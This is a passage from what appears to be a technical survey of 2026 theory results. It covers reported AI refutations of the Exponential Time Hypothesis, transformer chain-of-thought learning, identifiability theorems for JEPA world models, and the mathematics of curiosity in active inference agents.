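### The conjectures after the refutations of 2026

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is a widely held conjecture about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. According to ETH, any algorithm for 3-SAT takes time exponential in n. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted the hypothesis.

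*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time of the new algorithms as 2^O(n log log n / √log n). The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n, but that is enough to refute ETH. Even if the constant hidden in the O were 1, the exponent would not fall to n/2 until n reached 2^256, or about 10^77 variables. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates, with a simplified model of the running time, that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables.

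The refutation is probably correct. OpenAI said it had verified its proof in Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, according to The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed ETH, were helping to organise an independent review when AFP interviewed them for The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*. Genewein and colleagues still call the refutations "candidate", while Brunner and colleagues treat ETH as false and show that many results based on it still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, if one assumes a weaker hypothesis from 1990.

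None of the results above about chain of thought assumes ETH. They rely on differences between TC⁰, NC¹, TC¹ and P, and every problem in these classes already has a polynomial-time algorithm. An algorithm for 3-SAT that beats exponential time but is still far slower than polynomial doesn't show that any of these classes are equal. The new algorithms don't refute the conjecture about approximate counting either, because they take much more than polynomial time. That conjecture does seem more vulnerable, though, because the algorithms count satisfying assignments exactly and without randomness.

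Fast counting algorithms can help prove that circuits are limited. In *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting*, Wu and Wang (2026) use new counting algorithms to show that a very hard problem needs at least on the order of m√(log m)/log log m gates for infinitely many input lengths m. Separating TC⁰ from NC¹ would require proving a much stronger bound for a much easier problem, namely that constant-depth circuits with majority gates need more than polynomially many gates to compose permutations.

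Two claims from November don't do this either. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports proofs by OpenAI and Anthropic that some easily defined polynomials have no efficient arithmetic computation. This is an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem and does not settle it. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that circuits need more than linearly many gates to check a list for duplicates, which researchers have yet to confirm. Even if they do, the task is in TC⁰, because a constant-depth circuit can find duplicates by comparing all pairs at once.

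Whether TC⁰ equals P was open when Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August, and none of these claims settles it. But the refutation of ETH is a reason to give less weight to most researchers' belief that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. If the two classes are equal, a single pass could compose permutations, though perhaps only with vectors too long for any real computer.

### Learning to write the steps

All these results concern what a transformer can compute with suitable weights. Training may not find those weights, just as the greedy lever-puller may never settle on the better lever even though its table allows that choice.

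*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training finds weights that solve one family of tasks by chain of thought. Each problem is a chain of statements such as b = g(a), where a and b are variables and g is an action that turns one value into another. Given the first variable's value, the model has to write the values of the others in order. The variable names show which statement comes next, so the model needs no encoding of position.

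The network has a single layer with softmax attention. It is trained on short problems with the intermediate values written out, using gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps. Huang and colleagues prove that the network learns to solve these problems, and that how far it generalizes to longer ones depends on the type of action.

In the easier type, exactly one action leads from any given value to any other. On a dial with six positions, for example, only one rotation leads from 2 to 5. Rearranging a row of five objects also fits this type if the model writes down the whole row, since only one rearrangement turns a given row into another. For tasks of this type, a model trained on short problems also solves problems of length up to d^c, where d is the greatest length in the setting and c is a constant between 0 and 1.

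In the harder type, the model tracks the position of just one object. Of the 120 rearrangements of five objects, 24 move the object in position 2 to position 4, so a model that attends to a randomly chosen wrong rearrangement still gets the right answer about one time in five. Such distractors dilute the model's attention. Huang and colleagues prove that the model then generalizes only to a constant multiple of its training length.

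Self-training removes this restriction. The model solves problems of one length, trains on its own solutions, and can then solve problems twice as long. Going from 8 steps to 1,024 takes seven rounds. Huang and colleagues prove that the method reaches length d in a number of rounds proportional to log d, even though nobody supplies correct solutions for the longer problems.

In the experiments, models trained on rotations of six positions stayed almost perfectly accurate at lengths much longer than those in training, while models trained on permutations of five objects generalized only to slightly longer lengths. After several rounds of self-training, the permutation models did as well as the rotation models.

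Earlier proofs about training covered only tasks inside TC⁰, such as parity and linear regression. Composing permutations is outside TC⁰ if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, so this is the first proof that gradient descent can find a solution where a chain of thought should be necessary. The setting is still far from a commercial language model, which has many layers, learns from messy text and often has to learn without guidance which intermediate results to write. The proof covers only one family of tasks, so it does not settle the broader claims that general learning is intractable.

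### Theory and performance in 2026

Expressivity theorems predicted Xu and Sato's results on permutations well, but they did not predict what large systems would do in 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI claimed that an internal model had proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can develop a singularity in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort had begun only a week earlier and raised questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. The refutation of ETH followed seven weeks later.

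The theorems could not have predicted this because they don't distinguish a strong model from a weak one. Huang and colleagues cite a result showing that two layers and polynomially many steps are enough to simulate any circuit of polynomial size. A model that fails at school algebra can belong to the same class of networks as one that proves new theorems. They differ in size, training data and training method, none of which appears in the theorem.

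Complexity classes also describe infinite families of questions, so they don't measure the difficulty of a single question such as the Navier–Stokes problem. If a proof exists, a trivial program can print it, however hard the proof is to find. For the general task of finding proofs, the theory is only a loose guide. A transformer with polynomially many steps can check a formal proof, because checking is in P. If P ≠ NP, no such transformer can always find a short proof when one exists, but this doesn't show which particular proofs the transformer can't find.

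Limits on the network alone matter even less once it is part of a larger system. A model that can run code can compose a million permutations by writing a short loop, and it only has to produce those few lines itself. It can also save its work in files and open them later, so the context window no longer limits the length of the whole computation.

Genewein and colleagues' list of achievements for 2026 includes an AI system's translation of Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. At ten tokens a line, the source code comes to 5 million tokens, about twenty times the size of a 256,000-token context window. A model with such a window would have had to work through the program in parts.

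The TC⁰ bound still applies to each forward pass. A transformer combined with ordinary software also cannot compute anything uncomputable, by the same reasoning as in Lu's theorem about agents that rewrite themselves. Within those limits, performance depends on whether the model writes the right program and notices when it has gone wrong, and no expressivity theorem guarantees that training will teach it to do either.

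## Joint-embedding world models

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an agent that would learn mostly by watching the world and predicting what happens next, whereas a language model learns by predicting words. The agent would plan with the resulting world model, an internal representation that lets it predict the results of its actions. Researchers have proved several theorems about this design since late 2025, but nearly all concern its perception and world model.

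### LeCun's six modules

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes an architecture with six modules. Suppose a robot has to slide a cup across a table. The configurator sets up the other modules for this task, for example by adjusting perception to pick out the cup and ignore the wallpaper. The perception module estimates the current state of the world from the sensors, and the world model fills in facts that the sensors miss. The actor proposes a sequence of pushes, and the world model predicts the states that would follow.

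The cost module turns a state into one number, the agent's "discomfort". Part of this module, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and penalizes things such as damage and wasted energy. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future values of the intrinsic cost. Finally, a short-term memory stores current and predicted states and their costs.

LeCun assumes every module is differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change to each push would affect the predicted cost. The actor adjusts the pushes to lower that cost, outputs the first one, and plans again from the new state. For longer tasks, LeCun wants a hierarchy of world models. If the task were making crêpes, a higher level would predict the effects of steps such as mixing the batter, and these steps would become subgoals for a lower level that predicts hand movements.

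LeCun did not prove that such an agent would learn a correct world model or find good plans. Some parts of the design were too incomplete for a proof. The open questions Meta AI lists include how to train the critic, how to build and train the configurator, and how to use the memory. Huang (2026) adds in *VJEPA* that the hierarchical version had no concrete training objective or learning algorithm.

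### Predicting representations instead of pixels

The world model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Its encoder turns each observation into a representation, which is a list of numbers, and its predictor estimates the next representation from the current one. A model that predicts the pixels of a driving video has to predict every leaf on the roadside trees, though a driver only needs to anticipate the other cars. A JEPA's encoder can leave out the leaves because the system doesn't have to reconstruct the pixels. In the 2022 design, the predictor also has a variable for whatever the present doesn't determine, such as whether an approaching car will stop. Different values of this variable give different possible futures.

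Because the encoder is free to leave things out, it can map every observation to the same list of zeros. The predictor then achieves zero training error, but the representation contains no information, a failure called complete collapse. In dimensional collapse, the representations vary, but only within a few of the available dimensions. A model that has to reconstruct its input avoids complete collapse, because it cannot reconstruct different images from identical representations.

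For years, researchers prevented collapse with training tricks, such as having one network predict the output of a slowly updated copy of itself. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) replaces these tricks with a single extra term in the training objective, called SIGReg. It pushes the representations towards a standard Gaussian distribution, in which every coordinate follows a bell curve with variance 1, independently of the others. SIGReg projects each batch of representations onto random directions and penalises any projection that doesn't match this bell curve. The penalty is large if all the representations are the same.

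LeJEPA is simpler than the 2022 JEPA. It drops the separate predictor and, as *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) points out, the variable for uncertain outcomes. It only brings together the representations of two related views, such as nearby video frames or two crops of one photograph.

### When LeJEPA recovers the world's variables

A representation can avoid collapse and still scramble information about the world. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, May 2026) gives conditions under which LeJEPA is identifiable, meaning that training it to the optimum recovers the world's true hidden variables, up to stated symmetries.

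They describe the world by N hidden variables z, such as positions and colours. An unknown process g turns z into an observation, and the encoder turns the observation into a representation h(z). They make three assumptions about the world:

- The variables are independent, and each evolves without influence from the others.
- Both views have the same distribution.
- A variable's next value is a function of its current value plus independent noise.

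For the positive results, they also assume that each variable follows a standard bell curve and changes according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two views. With ρ = 0.9, a variable that is now at 2 will next be at 1.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.44.

The training objective is to minimise the alignment loss, E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖², subject to h(z) having a standard Gaussian distribution. This constraint is an idealisation, since SIGReg only approximates it.

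The first theorem states that the alignment loss is at least 2(1 − ρ)N and that only functions of the form h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection, reach this minimum. The optimal representation therefore contains all the hidden variables undistorted, though Q may mix them.

The proof shows that every nonlinear distortion lowers the correlation between the two views. The constraint fixes the variance of each coordinate at 1, so bringing the views closer is the same as raising their correlation. Any coordinate splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, and the part of degree d has correlation ρ^d between views. For ρ = 0.9, the first three correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. A coordinate with 90% of its variance in the linear part and 10% in the quadratic part has a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.891, compared with 0.9 for a purely linear one. The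 optimum is therefore linear, and the constraint makes it a rotation or reflection.

The second theorem is a converse. Among worlds that satisfy the three assumptions, only the Gaussian one guarantees that every optimum is linear. (Here the coordinates only need to have variance 1 and be uncorrelated with each other, not follow a full Gaussian distribution.) In other worlds, the function of a variable that is most correlated between views still always rises or always falls as the variable increases, but it is curved. For a particle that moves randomly between two walls, for example, this function is half a cosine wave. It is nearly flat near the walls, so the representation understates movements there.

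The third theorem covers imperfect training. Let δ be the alignment gap, meaning how far the loss is above its minimum, and let ε measure how far the coordinates are from being uncorrelated with variance 1, which is known as whitening. Then some rotation or reflection Q satisfies

E‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)).

For a correlation of 0.9, an alignment gap of 0.01 and perfect whitening, D = 0.01/0.18, or about 0.056, and the bound is about 0.059. D limits the amount of nonlinear distortion. Quadratic distortion raises the loss least, by 2(0.9 − 0.81) = 0.18 for each unit of variance moved from the linear to the quadratic part, so a gap of 0.01 allows at most 0.056 units. The squared term covers the remaining difference between the linear part and a true rotation. With eight hidden variables, the total variance is 8, so the error is below 1% of the total. But with a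 correlation of 0.99, the same gap gives a bound of 0.76, because linear and quadratic functions are then almost equally correlated between views.

The fourth theorem is that if h(z) = Qz, and rotating the state does not change the cost of a plan, then the best plan in the representation is also the best plan in the world, at the same cost. Distance to a goal works as a cost if the encoder maps the goal as well as the state, since rotations preserve distances. The theorem takes the effects of actions as given, but an agent would have to learn them separately.

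Klindt and colleagues checked all four proofs in Lean, taking some standard background results as axioms.

### Experiments inside and outside the assumptions

Klindt and colleagues measured recovery by R², the share of variance that a linear fit explains. On synthetic Gaussian worlds with up to 2,048 hidden variables, R² stayed above 0.999. With 4,096 variables it fell to 0.66, but larger training batches brought it back to 0.999. The encoder's structure matched the process that scrambled the variables, so these tests support the theorem but don't show that an ordinary network would do as well.

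In a two-dimensional test, the scrambling twisted the plane into a spiral but left the distribution of the data exactly Gaussian. The Gaussian constraint cannot rule out such a distortion. LeJEPA undid it only because the spiral lowers the correlation between views.

Klindt and colleagues also tested what happens when the assumptions fail. Recovery got worse when they drew the hidden variables from distributions with heavier or lighter tails than the Gaussian, as the second theorem predicts. They also trained encoders on images of a simulated arm with two joints. With joint angles drawn from a Gaussian, R² reached 0.95. With angles from 10,000 recorded episodes of the arm at work, the true angles explained at most half of the variance in the representation. Plans made with the first encoder were about as good as plans made with the true angles, while plans made with the second led the arm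 along longer paths. The recorded angles weren't Gaussian, and the two joints changed at different rates. Because the recordings broke several assumptions at once, the experiment doesn't show which failure mattered most.

Two other departures did less damage. When the representation had fewer dimensions than the world had variables, it kept as many dimensions of the hidden state as would fit. Adding a predictor barely changed recovery (0.988 with one, 0.989 without).

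The true hidden variables behind photographs are unknown, so Klindt and colleagues tested how well simple classifiers could read nine labelled factors from the representation. LeJEPA averaged 67.7%, compared with 58.9% for DINO, an older method trained on the same images. This result is expected if LeJEPA recovered the hidden variables, but a representation could also achieve it without recovering them.

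The Gaussian constraint may also fail in practice. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, searched for batches of 256 representations that would satisfy SIGReg while occupying only part of a 64-dimensional space. All the batches they optimised within 48 dimensions passed as Gaussian, and so did 90% of those within 32 dimensions. Larger batches made the check more reliable, but increasing the number of random directions did not. If a representation occupied only 32 of its 64 dimensions, with its variance spread evenly among them, ε in the third theorem would be 8. The error bound would then be at least 64, which is no lower than the error from guessing the average of every variable.

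Das and Chaudhari also found that SIGReg and the alignment loss conflict on photographs. The alignment loss favours shorter vectors for ambiguous images, because their crops tend to match less closely. But SIGReg pushes the vectors towards a standard Gaussian distribution, in which length is independent of direction. The two terms don't conflict in the Gaussian world of Klindt and colleagues, where every state is equally noisy and a rotation satisfies both. This suggests that photographs don't come from such a world. When Das and Chaudhari replaced SIGReg with a term that doesn't require length and direction to be independent, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection, rose by 1.8 points.

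### From training error to planning regret

Recovering the hidden variables is one route to good planning. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, take another, which doesn't require the representation to match any true variables. Their regret is the best plan's chance of reaching a goal minus the chosen plan's chance. For a plan of T steps, they prove that

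expected regret ≤ 2Tc√R,

where R is the training error for the worst action and c depends on how common the starting and goal states are.

For each action, they consider a table of how often it leads from each state to each other state. They show that training a JEPA with k-dimensional representations amounts to approximating this table, after rescaling, by a simpler one of rank k. R measures the error in this approximation. If R is small, an action whose predicted result is close to the goal is also likely to reach the goal.

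The bound grows with the length of the plan. With c = 1 and R = 0.0001, it is 0.02 for one step and 0.2 for ten. At 50 steps it reaches 1, which is uninformative because regret is a difference between two probabilities and can't exceed 1. Keeping the same bound for a plan twice as long requires a quarter of the training error.

For plans of more than one step, the theorem assumes that an action taken in a given state always has the same result and that the planner finds the action sequence predicted to end closest to the goal. The theorem's training objective uses a term other than SIGReg to prevent collapse.

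A further theorem gives a version of the bound for limited training data. It describes a trade-off in which more dimensions allow a better approximation of the table but make it harder to learn from a limited sample. The bound also includes a constant that more data doesn't reduce. If the number of possible states is finite, this constant is at least 1 by definition, so the bound cannot guarantee a good plan.

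### Recovering individual variables

A representation that matches the true state up to a rotation can still be hard to use. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to slide a cup left without moving a knife. Suppose two of the learned coordinates are (cup + knife)/√2 and (cup − knife)/√2. Together they contain all the information about both positions, but changing either one alone moves both objects. No test of the representation's distribution can reveal this mixing, because a standard Gaussian is unchanged by rotation. The fourth theorem of Klindt and colleagues doesn't help either, because a cost function that penalizes moving the knife changes when the state is rotated.

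In September 2026, Liu, Huang and Shi, in *I Act Therefore I Am*, showed how actions can separate the variables. They prove that each learned coordinate is an invertible function of exactly one hidden variable, under three main conditions:

- Observations determine the hidden state.
- For d hidden variables, there are at least 2d + 1 actions with sufficiently different effects.
- The training objective rewards accurate prediction of the next representation and also rewards high entropy, meaning that the representations are spread out.

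For ten variables, the second condition requires 21 actions. In the version with Gaussian noise, actions must change both the average outcome and how much outcomes vary. The condition fails if each push moves the cup a different distance but with the same amount of random error.

In simulations, Liu and colleagues scored how well each learned coordinate matched one true variable, with 1 as a perfect match. The score rose from 0.86 with five different actions to 0.96 with fifty. As they hid more of the observations, it fell from 0.96 to 0.53. On a simulated control task, a competing JEPA contained nearly all the information about the state (R² = 0.989), but its matching score was only 0.485 because its coordinates mixed the variables together.

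Zheng and colleagues separate the variables without using actions. They assume that each hidden variable affects a different set of observed quantities, such as pixels. A coordinate that mixes the cup and the knife affects the pixels of both, so the unmixed representation has the fewest links between coordinates and pixels. Their theorem also assumes that effects don't cancel out and that the starting representation is already correct up to a rotation.

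### How the assumptions differ

| Result | The world | Actions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klindt and colleagues | Independent Gaussian variables with noise | None | Recovers the variables up to a rotation or reflection |
| Cui and colleagues | No particular hidden variables; no randomness in plans of several steps | Yes | Bounds planning regret |
| Liu and colleagues | Variables may depend on each other's past values | At least 2d + 1, with different effects | Recovers each variable, possibly stretched |
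| Zheng and colleagues | As in Klindt and colleagues, and each variable affects different observations | None | Recovers each variable up to its sign |

These results are difficult to combine. Klindt and colleagues' result requires noise between views, while the regret bound for longer plans allows no randomness once the action is known. Both conditions can hold only if the actions supply all the noise, as when an arm moves in response to random pushes and nothing else disturbs it. The training objectives also differ, so a proof about one objective doesn't automatically apply to a system trained with another.

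### How realistic are independent Gaussian variables?

Klindt and colleagues defend the Gaussian assumption with two arguments, which they acknowledge are not evidence. The first is that, for a given mean and variance, a Gaussian assumes the least additional structure. The second is that many quantities that matter for a task are sums of small effects, and such sums tend towards a bell curve. This second argument doesn't apply to a light switch, which has only two positions, or to a cup that is usually either on the shelf or in the sink.

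Directions and angles don't fit a Gaussian either, because they wrap around. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026) shows that other distributions can also allow linear recovery when the variables lie on a curved surface. For viewing directions spread evenly over a sphere, training towards a spherical distribution gave an R² of 0.998, while training towards a Gaussian gave 0.669. For the two angles of a jointed arm, the matching target gave 0.996 in half of the runs and much lower values in the rest, while the Gaussian target gave 0.493. But a designer has to know the shape of the hidden variables in advance to choose the right target.

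Independence may be an even stronger assumption. A moving ball's next position depends on its velocity, so the two don't evolve independently, whatever their distributions. Liu and colleagues allow this kind of dependence.

Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *Identifiability Without Gaussianity*, object that every variable in the Gaussian world keeps returning to an average, while variables in the physical world do not. Their claim about the physical world is true of only some variables, such as the total distance a car has travelled. The temperature of a room with a thermostat does return to an average.

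Klindt and colleagues suggest that their third theorem helps when the assumptions hold only approximately. The theorem allows for imperfect training, but it still assumes a Gaussian world, so it gives no bound on the error in a world that is only nearly Gaussian. More practically, they suggest collecting data through exploration that resembles a random walk. A designer can do this for the joints of a robot arm but not for the traffic around a car.

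### Modules that still have no theorem

The theorems cover the perception module and parts of the world model. Liu and colleagues include the effects of actions, and Huang claims to prove that representations from a probabilistic version of JEPA can contain everything an agent needs for optimal control. But none of these results covers the hierarchy of world models that LeCun wanted for long tasks.

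The only result for the actor is the regret bound, which assumes that the actor finds the best plan according to the world model. LeCun's actor would improve its plan by small adjustments, so it could stop at a poor one.

No theorem covers the configurator, the critic or the short-term memory as parts of this design. The intrinsic cost needs no proof about learning, because the designer fixes it, but nobody has shown that an agent that keeps it low will do what the designer intended. Theorems that capable agents must contain a world model don't settle these questions, and guarantees for separate modules don't necessarily combine into a guarantee for the whole agent. The planning theorems assume the goal or cost function is given, whereas LeCun's agent would get its costs from the cost module, adjusted for each task by the configurator.

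## Active inference

Active inference uses a single probability model both to predict the world and to decide which states are bad, whereas LeCun's agent has a separate module for each. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed active inference as an account of how brains perceive and act, and researchers now use it to build artificial agents too.

*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2026) traces active inference to Hermann von Helmholtz, who regarded perception as unconscious inference from sensations to their causes. Friston extended this to action. On his account, an animal predicts the sensations it needs to stay alive, such as a normal body temperature, and acts to make those predictions come true. Its goals are therefore part of what it predicts, and it needs no separate reward.

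### Variational free energy

The agent has a model p(s, o) of hidden states s and observations o. After an observation, it should hold the exact updated belief p(s | o), but for a realistic model this takes far too much computation. It therefore holds an approximate belief q(s) and adjusts it to lower the variational free energy

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s, o)] = −ln p(o) + KL[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)].

The agent can calculate every quantity in the first form, and the second form shows why a low F is desirable. The term −ln p(o) is the surprisal, which is large when the model gave the observation a low probability. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are equal.

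For example, suppose an agent assigns fire a probability of 0.1, and smells smoke in 90% of cases with a fire and 10% of cases without one. If it smells smoke and keeps its old belief, F is 2.08. If it raises the probability of fire to 0.5, which is the exact answer here, F falls to 1.71, the surprisal of smelling smoke. No change of belief can lower F further, so the agent would have to act to get different observations.

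### Expected free energy

An agent that is still planning has no observations from which to calculate F. Active inference agents usually score a plan π by its expected free energy instead, and prefer plans with a low score:

G(π) = E_q[−ln p̃(o)] − I_q(s; o).

Here q is the agent's prediction of what will happen under the plan, and p̃ is a distribution that gives high probability to the outcomes the agent prefers. The first term, the goal-seeking part, is the expected surprise relative to those preferences. The second, the information-seeking part, is how much the agent expects the observations to reduce its uncertainty about the hidden state. Both are measured in nats, and the result of a fair coin toss carries 0.69 nats.

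Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, write the preferences as ln p̃ = βr + a constant, where r is a reward and β is called the precision. Minimising G then means maximising

expected reward + w × expected information, with w = 1/β.

Suppose an active inference robot can take a known path with a reward of 0.5, or a side passage with a reward of 0.3 that reveals which of two equally likely doors is locked. Learning which door is locked gives the robot 0.69 nats of information, and w is the weight it puts on each nat. It takes the passage if 0.3 + 0.69w is more than 0.5, which requires w to be above about 0.29, even if it will never use either door. AIXI, by contrast, gives up reward for information only when it expects to earn more reward later.

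### The dispute over the foundation

The name suggests that G is the expected value of F. Kenny's derivation, which first appeared in November 2025, finds that it isn't. Averaging F over the observations the agent predicts gives

E_q[F] = E_q[−ln p(o)] + E_q KL[q(s | o) ‖ p(s | o)],

where the model p now includes the preferences. The first term matches the goal-seeking part of G. But the second is never negative, so the true average contains no bonus for information. If two plans lead to equally surprising observations and the agent's inference is exact, both have the same expected F, even if only one of them reveals the result of a coin toss. G favours that plan by 0.69 nats.

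Kenny shows that deriving the usual formula from the true average takes two approximations. The first assumes that future observations will leave the agent's belief about the state unchanged. The second replaces the model p(s, o) with q(s | o)p(o). Together they make states and observations independent, so the information term should be zero. Kenny credits a 2021 paper by Beren Millidge and colleagues with noticing that the first approximation is needlessly restrictive. Some tutorials take the usual formula as a definition.

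The claim that perception and action follow from one principle depends on whether expected free energy (G) is an average of variational free energy (F). If it were, an agent that minimised free energy would have to be curious. Because G is not an average of F, curiosity is a design choice that researchers have to justify by how well curious agents perform.

The choice of algorithm also depends on the objective. A standard method for minimising F updates the belief about each time step in turn, and no update raises F. That guarantee holds for objectives that are Kullback–Leibler divergences, and G is not one. Kenny proposes treating future states and observations as further hidden variables and minimising a single divergence over past and future. For the future, this divergence equals the true average of F minus the entropy of the predicted observations. Kenny leaves it to experiments to test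 whether this entropy term helps an agent plan.

Theorems about the behaviour of agents that minimise G don't need the derivation, because they can take the formula as given.

### Planning as a convex problem

*Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf, July 2026) connected the formula to the theory of reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process is a world in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. An ordinary reinforcement learner's expected reward is linear in its occupancies, which are the probabilities of being in each state and taking each action at each step. If one room gives a reward of 1 and another gives none, a learner that is in the first room with probability 0.3 has an expected reward of 0.3.

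The goal-seeking part of G is linear in the same way, but the information-seeking part is curved. Milosevic and colleagues prove that, for a fixed world model, minimising G amounts to minimising

(a linear cost of the occupancies) − Σ(t) H(ρₜ),

where H(ρₜ) is the entropy of the agent's distribution over states at step t. This function is convex, or bowl-shaped, and so is the set of occupancies the agent can achieve. A search therefore can't get stuck in a plan that is better than its neighbours but worse than the best.

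The best plan by this measure may still send the agent to places it likes less. Suppose the agent can always tell which of two rooms it is in, and its preferences give the better room a probability of 0.8 and the worse one 0.2. Each step's score is the divergence between the agent's probabilities of being in each room and its preferred ones. Always choosing the better room scores 0.22, while deliberately going to the worse room one time in five scores 0, the best possible score. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that this bonus for varied states can make regret grow in proportion to time even if the agent knows the world's rules and rewards perfectly.

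Milosevic and colleagues also give an algorithm that, in each round, calculates how often the current policy would visit each state, adds a bonus that is larger for rarely visited states, and then improves the policy slightly. Ignoring a constant shared by all states, a state visited 1% of the time gets a bonus of 4.6 nats, and one visited half the time gets 0.7. After K rounds, the policy's score is at most a constant times 1/K below the best score, so ten times as many rounds cut the guaranteed gap to a tenth.

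The 1/K rate applies to rounds of planning inside a fixed model. If the agent refits its model between episodes, the policy affects the data, which affect the model, which affects the next policy. Reinforcement learning theorists call such problems performative, and the rate doesn't cover them.

### How much curiosity is enough

*Curiosity is Knowledge* deals with agents that do learn from real observations. In this February 2026 paper, Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) study an agent that at each step chooses the action with the highest value of

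w × (expected information about s) − (expected cost),

where s is whatever unknown the designer wants it to learn. Their main condition, sufficient curiosity, is

w ≥ the smallest ratio, over all actions, of expected cost to expected information.

In other words, at least one action must provide enough information to justify its expected loss. The agent can check this because it can calculate both quantities from its own beliefs.

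For a discrete unknown, Li and colleagues prove that the expected probability the agent still gives to false hypotheses is at most ε after

T ≥ w̄H₀ / (Aε)

steps, where w̄ is the largest weight used, H₀ is the initial uncertainty and A measures how well the agent's actions tell the hypotheses apart. With 16 equally likely hypotheses, H₀ is 2.77 nats. If w̄ = 2, A = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, about 1,100 steps are enough. Doubling the weight doubles this number, so curiosity beyond the required minimum weakens the guarantee.

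A is the average amount by which the false hypotheses predict a higher cost for the chosen action than the true hypothesis does. The agent cannot check A, because it depends on which hypothesis is true. If the false hypotheses are too optimistic, the condition fails. If every outcome has the same cost, A is zero and the theorem gives no finite bound, though a purely curious agent might still learn quickly.

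The second theorem bounds regret when the agent is optimising an unknown smooth function. It adds three terms:

- w̄ρ, where ρ is the most information that T observations could give
- a term of order √(Tρ), up to a logarithmic factor
- the sum over all steps of B, the largest error in the agent's estimate of cost.

For functions smooth enough that ρ grows slowly, the second term grows more slowly than T, and so does the first if the weight stays bounded. The third term can grow in proportion to T. If B stays at 0.1, for example, it adds 1,000 over 10,000 steps. The agent can't calculate B, because that would require knowing the true cost.

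The required weight can also grow without limit. An agent that has learned a lot has little left to find out, but noise may still keep the expected cost of every action above, say, 0.1. Once no action offers more than 0.001 nats of information, the weight must be at least 100, and the w̄ρ term becomes large.

### A gallery of irrelevant pictures

In October 2026, Kandemir and Çelikok constructed a world in which curiosity does nothing but harm. In each episode, the agent chooses between two paths. One leads to a plain room that always looks the same and pays 0.5. The other leads to a gallery that pays 0.4 and shows two pictures, one after the other, each drawn at random from a large collection. The pictures have no effect on the reward. (The room, the gallery and the figures are an illustration; the paper describes abstract states.)

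The agent knows the rewards, where each path leads, and which observations belong to the gallery. It only has to learn how often each picture appears, and it gets a bonus for information about these frequencies. It starts with the belief it would have if it had seen every picture once. Seeing a picture for the first time therefore doubles that picture's count, and at the start each of the two pictures provides about 0.42 nats of information.

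With w = 2, the gallery is at first worth 0.4 + 2 × 0.84, or about 2.1, so the agent goes there. The proof shows that each picture carries at least 0.09 nats until the number of visits reaches half the size of the collection. Until then the bonus for one picture alone is at least 0.18, which outweighs the 0.1 the agent gives up. The proof uses a cautious bound. Working out the information directly gives a much longer detour:

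| Pictures | Visits guaranteed by the proof | Visits, calculated directly | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | about 1,900 | about 190 |
| 1,000 | 500 | about 19,000 | about 1,900 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | about 190,000 | about 19,000 |

If the collection has at least twice as many pictures as there are episodes, the agent never chooses the plain room. These figures are for an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action. One that chooses partly at random still visits the gallery more than half the time during the period the proof covers.

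The comparison agent is GOLF, an algorithm from 2021. It keeps every estimate of long-term reward that is consistent with its data and acts on the most optimistic one. All the pictures have the same value, so GOLF doesn't need to tell them apart. Its regret bound grows roughly with the square root of time and doesn't depend on the number of pictures.

Kandemir and Çelikok disclose that AI agents found the paper's counterexamples after long exchanges in which the two researchers made many of the strategic decisions. This proof is short enough to check by hand.

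### Can the designer tune curiosity?

Lowering w from 2 to below 0.12 would keep this agent from ever entering the gallery. But that threshold depends on the difference of 0.1 between the two rewards, which this agent knows and most agents have to learn. For any fixed weight, the same construction works if the difference is small enough, though the agent then loses less reward in each wasted episode.

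A low weight causes the opposite problem. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes. After 100 tries, the agent's estimate of their probabilities is typically off by 0.05, while another try offers only about 0.005 nats of information. After 10,000 tries, these fall to 0.005 and 0.00005. The bonus shrinks much faster than the error it is meant to offset. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that for any fixed weight there is a four-state world in which an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action has at least a 1 in 24 chance of abandoning the best action for good, much like the greedy lever-puller.

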